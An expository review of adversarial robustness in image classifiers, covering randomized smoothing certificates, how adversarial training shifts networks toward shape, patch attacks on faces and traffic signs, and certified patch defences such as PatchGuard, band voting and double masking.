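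AutoAttack cannot prove that no harmful change exists. Gaussian randomized smoothing can, with a stated probability, for changes with a limited L2 norm. The method replaces a network f with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote can't change within the radius

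$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. If we only know that the other labels share the remaining probability, we can set $p_B=1-p_A$, and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

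If σ = 0.5 and f labels at least 99% of the noisy copies "dog", the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that still gives 99% "dog" votes under the noise. For a change in a given direction, this network has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, with everything on one side classified as "dog". The image is 2.33σ from the boundary, because the noise carries it across 1% of the time. A change of length r towards the boundary reduces the share of "dog" votes to $\Phi(2.33-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until r reaches 2.33σ. For any other network with the same 99%, the share falls no faster, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how f works inside.

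In practice $p_A$ has to be estimated, which limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog", we can say with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. To certify a radius of 3 with this many copies, σ would have to be about 0.79. Noise that strong hides most of an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A radius of 1.16 is also small compared with the change a patch can make. Turning one black pixel white has a norm of 1.73, which is outside the radius. In a 224-by-224 colour image, the same radius covers every L∞ change up to 0.003, which is less than one 8-bit step. Within that radius, however, the certificate holds even against attacks not yet invented. Croce and colleagues are suspicious of randomised defences but make an exception for smoothing because it comes with a proof.

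### Three architectures before and after adversarial training

Robust accuracy measures only a network's outputs. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) examines what adversarial training changes inside the network. It compares standard and pixel-robust versions of three convolutional networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. AlexNet dates from 2012 and has only five convolutional layers, while the other two are deeper.

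For the pixel-robust versions, Chen and colleagues used the same recipe as Bansal and colleagues, with an L2 radius of 3.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard → pixel-robust | Accuracy under PGD, standard → pixel-robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% → 39.83% | 0.18% → 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% → 43.57% | 0.08% → 31.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% → 57.90% | 0.35% → 36.11% |

Adversarial training clearly worked, but the test used the same seven-step PGD attack as training, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures. The loss in clean accuracy is roughly two to three times the average that Bunzel found, partly because these are older networks and training recipes.

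The loss of accuracy makes the two versions of a network hard to compare, since a weaker classifier might do worse on any altered image. Chen and colleagues therefore ran most of their later tests on photographs that both versions label correctly. For ResNet-50, there were 27,343 such photographs.

### Smoother filters

The first-layer filters of the pixel-robust networks look smoother, and edge detectors that were colourful in standard AlexNet are often black and white in the pixel-robust version. Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values, so smoother filters have lower total variation.

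A toy example with two filters, each covering four neighbouring pixels, shows why smoothness matters. The averaging filter has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the alternating filter has weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Fine noise of (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) shifts the averaging filter's output by 0 and the alternating filter's by 2ε. If all four pixels rise by ε, the averaging filter's output shifts by 2ε and the alternating filter's by 0. A smooth filter therefore blocks fine noise but passes broad changes, such as the inside of a grey square.

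To see whether this happens in a real network, Chen and colleagues added faint Gaussian noise to photographs and measured the total variation of AlexNet's channels before and after. The noise hardly changed the total variation in the first layer of the pixel-robust version, but in standard AlexNet it passed through and made most channels rougher.

This explanation fits AlexNet better than the other two networks. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for the filters and for three kinds of ordinary image damage, with the standard version first and the pixel-robust version second.

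| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total variation of filters | 110.20 → 63.59 | 36.53 → 22.79 | 18.35 → 19.96 |
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 10.79% → 55.95% | 56.36% → 26.56% | 45.72% → 33.57% |
| Accuracy after JPEG compression | 72.65% → 87.50% | 80.73% → 83.93% | 82.71% → 86.60% |
| Accuracy in artificial fog | 27.71% → 1.59% | 65.16% → 12.00% | 64.46% → 3.72% |

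ResNet-50 is an exception in the first row. Its earliest filters became smoother, but the average over all its layers rose slightly. The second row is a bigger problem for the explanation, because the pixel-robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 handle noisy photographs worse than the standard versions do. If smooth filters were enough to block random noise, they should do better. Smoother early filters probably contribute to robustness, but they can't fully explain it.

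The results for JPEG compression and fog fit the toy example. Compression mostly disturbs fine detail, and all three pixel-robust networks perform better on compressed images. Fog adds a broad haze, and their accuracy falls sharply. Croce and colleagues found the same for fog on CIFAR-10, where a standard model scored 74.4% and three pixel-robust models scored 22.0% to 38.8%. However, they add that adversarial training improves the average score across many kinds of damage on CIFAR-10.

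Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, split photographs from Caltech-256, a set of 257 object categories, into coarse detail (gradual changes in brightness) and fine detail (rapid changes). Given only the coarse detail, a standard ResNet-18 labelled 15.8% of the images correctly and a pixel-robust one 71.1%. Given only the fine detail, the standard network scored 16.5% and the pixel-robust one 3.6%. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure, whichever layer does the filtering.

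### From texture to shape

Coarse structure includes an object's outline, and fine detail includes much of its texture. To test whether a network follows shape or texture, Chen and colleagues used pictures that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had made in 2019. The shape and texture in each picture conflict, as in a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. The network can answer "cat" (shape), "elephant" (texture) or something else. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

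Averaged over the three architectures, the standard versions followed shape 25% of the time and the pixel-robust versions 67%. For ResNet-50, the figure rose from 22.20% to 70.36%. These percentages exclude pictures given a label that matched neither cue, which made up between 27% and 44% of the 1,200 pictures.

Results on pictures with little or no texture support the same conclusion. On photographs reduced to pure black and white, accuracy rose from 16.96% for the standard ResNet-50 to 53.89% for the pixel-robust one, and on plain silhouettes from 3.95% to 22.30%.

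The pixel-robust networks contain fewer channels that detect whole objects than the standard networks do. Chen and colleagues compared each channel with human-drawn outlines of about 1,400 concepts and named it after the concept it matched best. The pixel-robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard version, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. Channels in the pixel-robust AlexNet also responded to fewer concepts each.

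To find out what these channels contribute, the researchers switched them off one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In standard AlexNet, switching off a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the pixel-robust version, it changed about the same number of each. A channel that detects stripes can help to find the edge of a bottle as well as the coat of a zebra, so knowing which concept a channel matches best doesn't tell us much about how the network uses it.

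Networks may become robust because they rely on shape, or the two may be separate effects of the same training. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, tested this for ordinary damage such as blur and noise. They trained one ResNet-18 with photographs repainted in the style of paintings and another with line drawings of the edges. The network trained on edges relied on shape slightly more, but only the one trained on repainted photographs became considerably more robust. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that shape bias was a by-product. They did not test adversarial attacks, but their results show that a network can rely more on shape without becoming much more robust, whereas Chen and colleagues show only that the two rise together.

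The kind of attack used in training matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained a network on images that an attacker had altered by slight warping instead of added noise, and the network was about as weak against PGD as a standard model.

### Shuffled squares

If pixel-robust networks depend on outlines, their accuracy should drop when the outlines break up but the texture remains. Chen and colleagues cut photographs into grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 squares and shuffled the squares. In a 224 × 224 image, the squares are 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide.

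Both versions of each network labelled all the intact photographs correctly. On the shuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50 averaged 58.04% accuracy over the three grids, and the pixel-robust version averaged 34.46%. Average accuracy was also lower for the pixel-robust versions of AlexNet (16.92%, against 34.59% for the standard version) and GoogLeNet (31.15%, against 49.74%).

However, two versions that are equally accurate on the intact photographs may not be equally good classifiers. A weaker network may have been right by a narrow margin that any disturbance would erase. Zhang and Zhu's earlier experiment controls for this with an under-trained standard network whose clean accuracy is about the same as that of some pixel-robust networks. For each network, their Caltech-256 figures count only the photographs it labelled correctly before the shuffle.

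| ResNet-18 version | Clean accuracy | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 84.76% | 51.50% | 10.84% |
| Standard, under-trained | 69.04% | 75.59% | 33.41% | 6.03% |
| Pixel-robust, L2 radius 8 | 69.75% | 63.36% | 22.19% | 8.48% |
| Pixel-robust, L∞ radius 8/255 | 66.41% | 58.13% | 20.14% | 7.70% |

The fairest comparison is between the under-trained network and the one with an L2 radius of 8, because their clean accuracies differ by less than a point. On the 4 × 4 grid, under-training alone lowers accuracy by 18 points, and adversarial training lowers it by another 11. So more than half of the raw gap comes with lower accuracy in general, and the rest is specific to adversarial training. The part specific to adversarial training makes up most of the gap on the 2 × 2 grid and disappears on the 8 × 8 grid, where the pieces are too small for any network to classify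 images well.

Accuracy on the 2 × 2 grid also depended on the strength of the training, falling steadily from 78.11% to 58.13% as Zhang and Zhu raised the L∞ training radius from 1/255 to 8/255.

These results show that pixel-robust networks depend more on how the large parts of a picture fit together, but not how they react when one region disappears. Shuffling keeps every pixel but moves nearly all of them, breaks every long outline and adds false straight edges where the squares meet. A grey square over one region destroys the pixels underneath and leaves the rest of the picture in place.

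Relying on shape could make a network either more or less vulnerable to a covered region. If a square hides a dog's ear, a network that follows the outline and one that recognises fur both keep most of what they rely on. If the square hides the one contour that separates a dog from a wolf, the network that follows the outline may fail first. Only tests that cover or replace regions can show whether relying on shape helps or hurts, because the shuffling scores don't measure this and involve no attacker who picks the worst square.

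### Newer architectures

All of these networks are convolutional, but many of the current leading classifiers are transformers, which first cut the image into small squares and then relate the squares to one another. Findings about smooth filters may not apply to them.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255, divide pictures into categories as people do. For each pair of networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which the two disagreed strongly (one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car"). Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

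None of the four networks stood out as closer to people than the others. Each agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures aimed at it, while the majority view of other people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' low scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because on every picture one of the two networks agrees with a given person and the other doesn't, so the average over all four has to be about 50%.

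A fairer comparison uses 17 other pixel-robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. The experiment did not measure reliance on shape, but its results count against the idea that robustness to pixel noise gives a network human-like perception.

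Reznik and colleagues point out that their pictures could lie outside the norm balls that adversarial training covers, as photographs with a sticker or a large grey square usually do.

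## Testing robustness to adversarial patches

AutoAttack covers only pixel-wise perturbations. To test a network against patches, a researcher has to choose how large the patch is, where it goes, what it contains and how long the optimiser runs. A weak choice for any of these makes the network look more robust than it is, and different choices make studies hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they revisited 11 defences for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, they judged the existing evaluations inconsistent and incomplete.

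### Size, position, content and steps

Even a very small patch can make a standard network misclassify most images. *MRCert* reports attacks on a vision transformer, using 500 ImageNet photographs. When the patch was a square 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, the transformer labelled 14.6% of the photographs correctly. At 32 pixels, it labelled none correctly. Robust accuracy against patches therefore means little unless the patch size is stated.

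A test can fix the patch's position, choose it at random or search for one that fools the network. Suppose a patch fools a network at 5% of the possible positions on every photograph. Placing the patch once at random would give a robust accuracy of 95%. Ten independent random tries per photograph would give about 60%, and trying every position would give 0%. A fixed position makes sense for objects such as spectacles, which can only go in one place, but it doesn't measure robustness to a sticker that an attacker can put anywhere.

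A patch's content can be universal, meaning one pattern for all images, or optimised for each image. A universal patch is more practical for an attacker, who can print it once, but it is a weaker test, especially if the attacker optimised it on other networks. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised universal patches on three networks and tested them on others. The patches covered 5% of the image, but GoogLeNet, which was not one of the three, still had an accuracy of 46.9%. By contrast, in *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with patches that covered only 3% of the image, and it mislabelled 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

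The number of optimisation steps matters as much for patches as it does for pixel noise. When Wu and colleagues tested a pixel-robust network with stickers on stop signs, its accuracy was 57.5% after 10 attack steps, 45% after 100 and 42.5% after 1,000. Stopping after 10 steps would have overstated its robustness by 15 percentage points.

### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

Wu and colleagues tested whether training against pixel noise protects a network from attacks that use printed objects. They simulated the objects digitally, which makes the attack easier because a real print also has to work from different angles.

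For the first test, they retrained a face-recognition network to tell ten people apart. The standard version identified 98.94% of the test photographs correctly. The attacker could take up to 300 steps to optimise the colours inside a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the pixels.

Several pixel-robust versions were tested against this attack, some trained at an L∞ radius of 4/255 or 8/255 and others trained in stages, with the radius doubling up to 32/255. The version most robust to the frames, trained at 8/255, had an accuracy below 70% on unaltered faces and below 40% once the attack was strong enough. The versions trained in stages did better on unaltered faces but were much less robust to the frames. With Gaussian smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak attacks and often close to 0% against strong ones, whereas guessing among ten people would give about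 10%.

The second test used 40 photographs of stop signs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with stickers in fixed places. After 1,000 steps, the standard network recognised 25% of the signs, the best pixel-robust network 42.5%, and the best smoothed network 62.5%.

The pixel-robust network's lead over the standard one is seven signs, or 17.5 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 10 points, so this is weak evidence that the training helped at all. The smoothed network's lead, averaged over five runs, is more convincing. But smoothing was the worst method on faces, so it isn't a general defence against patches.

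To check whether these failures came from poor training, Wu and colleagues attacked the networks with the kind of noise they were supposed to resist. On faces, 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255 reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0%, while a network trained in stages up to 16/255 kept 73.62%. Against changes with an L2 norm of 3, a smoothed network kept 82.98% and the standard one 3.19%. On traffic signs, the pixel-robust network also resisted the noise, with 86.76% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 24.65% for the standard one.

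The training had therefore made the classifier robust, but to the wrong set of perturbations. Eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of a 224-by-224 image contain about 3,260 pixels. If the attacker changes their values by 0.25 on average, the L2 norm of the change is about 25, roughly eight times the largest radius in the check.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

Wu and colleagues then designed an attack to train against. They reasoned that printed attacks come in many shapes but nearly all cover a small part of the scene, since anything larger would look suspicious. Their rectangular occlusion attack imitates this with a rectangle of fixed size:

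1. Slide a grey rectangle across the image, moving it five pixels at a time on faces and two on traffic signs, and record the loss at each position.
2. Fix the rectangle at the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside it, with a limit of half the pixel range. From mid-grey, this lets a pixel reach any value.

Separating the search from the optimisation greatly reduces computation. A 70 × 70 square on a face image has 31 × 31 = 961 positions at this spacing. Running 30 steps of PGD at every position would take 28,830 gradient computations, whereas the attack needs 961 ordinary classifications and 30 gradient computations. A faster version first adds up the squared gradients inside each rectangle, keeps the 30 positions with the highest totals (10 for signs), and tries the grey rectangle only there.

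The shortcut can miss the worst position because grey and optimised content don't always do the most harm in the same place. Suppose a linear classifier has two possible patch positions, each covering ten pixels that affect the score. At position A the pixels are white (1.0) and have a weight of 0.1 each. At position B they are mid-grey (0.5) and have a weight of 0.3 each. Grey lowers the score by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 at A and by nothing at B, so the search picks A. Black lowers the score by 1.0 at A, but would lower it by 1.5 at B.

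Wu and colleagues trained networks on this attack instead of the usual pixel-wise one, with rectangles covering about 10% of a face image or 5% of a traffic sign. The patch-trained networks were much more robust to the eyeglass frames than any pixel-robust or smoothed network, even though frames are not rectangles. On the stop signs with stickers, the version that searched all positions during training kept 90.5% accuracy after 1,000 steps, and the faster version kept 84%. Their accuracy on the full set of unaltered signs was 92.51% and 95.82%, compared with 98.69% for the standard network.

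A third test placed universal patches, designed to make the network give one particular label, in random positions and orientations. The table shows accuracy as the patch grows. "Pixel-robust" is the network trained in stages up to 16/255.

| Patch area | Faces: standard | Faces: pixel-robust | Faces: patch-trained | Signs: standard | Signs: pixel-robust | Signs: patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
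| None | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% | 98.38% | 96.77% | 94.69% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 88.41% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 72.30% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 58.71% |

Training against pixel noise can raise or lower a network's robustness to patches, depending on the task and the patch size. On faces, it made the network considerably less robust to patches of 5% and somewhat less robust to patches of 10%. It helped only against patches so large that the standard network's accuracy had nearly collapsed. On traffic signs, it helped at every patch size.

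The face network trained on rectangular patches with an area of about 10% also remained accurate on larger patches, up to an area of 20%. Its accuracy then fell from 81% to 24% as the patch area increased from 20% to 25%.

These are good results, but the attacks could have been stronger. The frames and stickers had fixed positions, and the universal patches were placed at random. A patch optimised for each image and placed at the worst position for the classifier would probably give lower figures.

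### Patch-trained networks against pixel noise

Wu and colleagues also tested the reverse transfer, from patch training to L∞ attacks, and found none on faces. At an L∞ radius of 2/255, the four patch-trained versions scored between 33.40% and 40.64%, below the standard network's 44.04%. At 8/255, all of them scored 0%.

Under pixel noise at 8/255, the patch-trained networks classified traffic signs with 39.02% to 46.86% accuracy, compared with 24.65% for the standard network. Wu and colleagues call their method largely unhelpful against pixel noise, which is fair for faces but understates the benefit on signs. The gain of 14 to 22 points is too large to be sampling error, since the traffic-sign test set has more than 1,100 images. But it is much smaller than the gain from training against pixel noise itself, which raised accuracy to 86.76%.

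### Partial transfer on ImageNet

Pintor and colleagues tested many more networks (127), but with a weaker attack. They made ten patches, each 50 pixels wide and meant to make a network predict one particular class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, then pasted them onto the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre.

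The table gives exact figures for 15 of the networks, including three standard networks, three pixel-robust ones and one trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The last column shows the accuracy with patches divided by the clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.7% | 46.9% | 0.67 |
| MobileNet, standard | 73.7% | 54.1% | 0.73 |
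| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 41.2% | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.72 |
| Best network with extra data (Yalniz) | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.92 |

The pixel-robust networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy than most of the standard networks. The patches made them predict the attack's target label on at most 0.5% of images, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the standard networks. The pixel-robust group was also more accurate under patches than its clean accuracy would predict, based on the trend across all 127 networks. This is the best evidence that robustness to pixel noise partly carries over to patches.

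This is still not strong evidence that pixel-robust networks resist patches. The patches came from standard networks, and pixel-robust networks rely on different features, so the patches may transfer badly to them. An attack optimised directly against a pixel-robust network could reduce its accuracy far more. The second ResNet-50 kept 48.6% accuracy here without any training against patches, but it is probably the same network that keeps 34.96% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The most likely reason for the difference is that the patch attack was weak. The table also shows that extra data helped more than adversarial training did, at least against these patches.

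Pintor and colleagues recognise that their test gives only an approximate score and suggest using it as a fast first check. They conclude that the pixel-robust networks are less robust to patches than to the noise the networks were trained against, and that researchers should evaluate defences on a wider range of attacks.

### Small receptive fields

All the results so far are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Several early defences tried to find the patch in an image and smooth it away, but attackers who knew how the defences worked could defeat them. Researchers therefore began to look for provable guarantees, called certificates. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a defence provably gives the right label, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

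Xiang and colleagues first asked why a patch covering 3% of the image could fool ResNet-50 almost every time. The network computes a grid of local features, each supplying evidence for every class, and then averages them. Each feature depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, larger than the whole image, so one patch can affect nearly every feature. The attack raised the share of features that favoured a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. It also produced a few extremely large values, which dominated the average.

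The PatchGuard defence uses a network with small receptive fields, for example 17 pixels wide, each of which produces one feature. If the fields start every 8 pixels, there are 26 × 26 = 676 of them, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 6 × 6 = 36. Averaging the features' class scores is still unsafe, because the patch can make those 36 scores very large. If the 640 clean features each give 1 point to "dog" and the other 36 each give 20 points to "toaster", then "toaster" wins by 720 to 640.

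PatchGuard therefore looks for a cluster of features with abnormally high values and removes it before adding up the evidence. High values created by the attacker get removed, and low ones can't outweigh the clean features. On images where the clean features have a large enough lead, this proves that the attacker can't change the prediction.

Small receptive fields reduce accuracy, because a network limited to regions 17 pixels wide can't recognise large shapes. Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* ranks defences by their certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch that covers 2% of the image. The best PatchGuard network on it has a certified accuracy of 26% and a clean accuracy of only 54.6%.

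### Voting over bands

In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced a method that takes a vote over narrow bands of the image, rather than over noisy copies of the whole image as Gaussian smoothing does. The network classifies each vertical band, say 19 pixels wide, with everything else hidden, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If the bands wrap around at the edge, an image 224 pixels wide has 224 of them.

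A patch of width w can only affect the bands that overlap it. With bands of width b, there are w + b − 1 of these. In the worst case, the patch takes all of these votes from the winner and gives them to the runner-up, so the label is safe if

$$n_1-n_2 > 2\,(w+b-1)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the vote counts of the winner and the runner-up.

A 32-pixel patch can affect 50 votes when the bands are 19 pixels wide, so the lead has to be more than 100 votes for the prediction to be certified. Suppose "dog" gets 140 votes, "cat" gets 30, and other labels share the remaining 54, which gives "dog" a lead of 110. If the patch moves 50 votes from "dog" to "cat", "dog" still wins 90 to 80. If the original vote had been 130 to 40, the same patch could have made it 80 to 90, so the prediction would not be certified.

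The defender doesn't need to know the size of the patch in advance. A lead of 110 protects against any patch up to 36 pixels wide. The patch's height makes no difference, because a taller patch doesn't touch more vertical bands.

The choice of network has a large effect on certified accuracy. With 19-pixel bands, the leaderboard lists 18.3% for a ResNet-50 and 38.3% for a vision transformer. A larger transformer reaches 45.4%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that transformers get better certificates than convolutional networks, and that masking has since overtaken voting.

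### Double masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide parts of the image instead of restricting what the network sees, so their method works with any classifier. They start with a set of masks large enough and close enough together that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k masks along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

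$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, except at the edge, where the last gap is smaller. There are 36 of them. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and classify the image again with that mask plus each of the 36 masks in turn. If all these labels agree with the minority label, return it.
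3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

A clean image gets a certificate if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 masked images to check.

To see why this condition is enough, suppose a photograph of a dog meets it and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask covers the patch completely. Under that mask, the patched and clean photographs are identical, so the label is "dog". The 36 labels therefore can't all agree on a wrong answer. If some other mask gives the minority label "cat", step 2 tries every possible second mask with it. One of these covers the patch and gives "dog", so "cat" fails. If "dog" is the minority label, it passes, because the mask that covers the patch gives "dog" whatever the second mask is. If "dog" is the majority label, every wrong minority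 label fails and step 3 returns "dog".

The condition involves only removed regions. This is enough because the defence itself removes parts of the image, though robustness to a grey square doesn't normally imply robustness to a patch whose content the attacker can choose. If the network is robust to two blank squares that together hide up to 16% of the clean image, the complete procedure is robust to any 32-pixel patch. The guarantee applies to this procedure, not to the network alone, and it fails if the attacker also adds faint noise outside the patch.

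On ImageNet, double masking with a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. The defence runs the network at least 36 times per image, which is too slow for some uses. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines masking with small receptive fields and lets the user trade robustness for speed. Its fastest version takes about as long as an undefended network.

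### The best certified accuracy

The highest entry for this task on Xiang's leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 64.9% and a clean accuracy of 82.4%. It uses double masking with a network trained on photographs with masks placed where they most harmed its predictions.

Lyu and colleagues report a considerably higher 75.5% for a method that masks the image only once. At least six masks cover each possible patch. If the labels disagree, the method returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. By their formula, a 2% patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

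Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule returns the right label. Suppose six masks cover the patch and give the right label, "dog". If the patch makes the network answer "dog" under one of the other masks, "cat" under six and "fox" under the rest, then "dog" appears seven times and only "cat" appears exactly six times, so the method returns "cat". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out. For now, 64.9% is the safer figure for the best certified accuracy.

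A defence can certify more images if it may raise an alarm instead of giving a label. The leaderboard's best certified accuracy for this easier task is 74.6%. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can still do damage by triggering the alarm every time, for example in a car with no driver to take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several of these defences with real attacks. On ImageNet, most of the defences succeeded only slightly more often than the proofs guaranteed, so the certificates were not overly cautious.

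Double masking is also limited to certifying clean photographs, while a camera may deliver one that already contains a patch. If the patch has changed the label, covering it with a mask changes the label back, so the masked copy's label differs from the original prediction and the check fails. *MRCert* addresses this with combinations of up to four masks. Among ImageNet photographs that the network mislabeled because of a 16-pixel patch, it recovered and certified the right label for 35.1%, compared with 24.8% for 32-pixel patches.

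Double masking also depends heavily on how well the network handles missing regions. In tests on German traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that double masking certified only 1.7% of images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another, because the masks caused errors. With this defence, the first network was 72.8% accurate against real patches, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.7% and 72.8%. Training on masked images raised the two networks' certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered their clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

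## Testing robustness to removed regions and superpixel-shaped noise

Double masking can certify a photograph only if the network still labels it correctly with two regions blanked out, and many ordinary networks fail at this. Researchers can test this without an attacker by replacing patches or superpixels with a plain filler and counting how many labels stay correct. Superpixel-shaped noise, which leaves the picture recognisable, needs a separate test.

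### Removing regions step by step

A region-removal test works as follows:

1. Divide each image into segments, using a grid or an algorithm such as SLIC.
2. Choose a fraction q of the segments, at random or in order of importance.
3. Replace their pixels with a filler, such as black, an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy.
4. Classify the altered images and record the share A(q) that get the right label.
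5. Repeat with larger fractions and plot A(q) against q.

A 224 × 224 image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to remove half of them. A random test tries only a few of these, so A(0.5) is an average over selections. The worst selection could do much more harm, so random removal is a milder test than any of the attacks on patches.

Removing regions in order of importance is a common way to grade attribution maps. In *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) covered up the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten stages, once starting with the lowest-scored pixels in the map and once with the highest. If the map is good, the average probability of the original label should be high in the first case and low in the second. For LIME, the gap between the two averages was 15.0 points with a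 7 × 7 grid and 17.4 points with 49 SLIC superpixels, so the choice of segments affects the result.

However, Pihlgren and Främling used an average colour both to make the maps and to evaluate them, so a map that mainly shows how the network reacts to that colour could score well.

### Half of the image missing

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random 16-pixel patches in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged accuracy over five runs. With half of each image missing, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many weights as ResNet-50, scored 70%. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, still scored 37% with 90% of each image missing.

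DeiT-S reached 70% accuracy with only half of the image visible, so that half must usually have contained enough evidence to identify the object. Lost information therefore can't explain most of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. Removing half of the patches also changed ResNet-50's final features more than DeiT-B's. The correlation between the features of the original and altered images was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B.

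The test could favour transformers because they divide an image into the same 16-pixel squares. To check this, Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks, changed the grid and removed single pixels at random. The transformers still did better each time, although their lead shrank considerably on a 4 × 4 grid, where each missing square is 56 pixels wide. RegNetY, a stronger family of convolutional networks, did better than ResNet-50 but clearly worse than even a small transformer.

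Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The DeiT networks learned from many randomly altered copies of the training images, and this heavy data augmentation may have helped them handle missing patches.

### Predictions that follow the mask

The transformer still did much better when both networks were trained with the same simple augmentation (random crops and flips). In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and removed them from ViT-S's input altogether.

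With half of the patches missing, ResNet-50 concentrated its predictions on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was treating the mask's black squares as part of the picture, and in one case it labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle". ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes, as it should on a test set where every class is about equally common.

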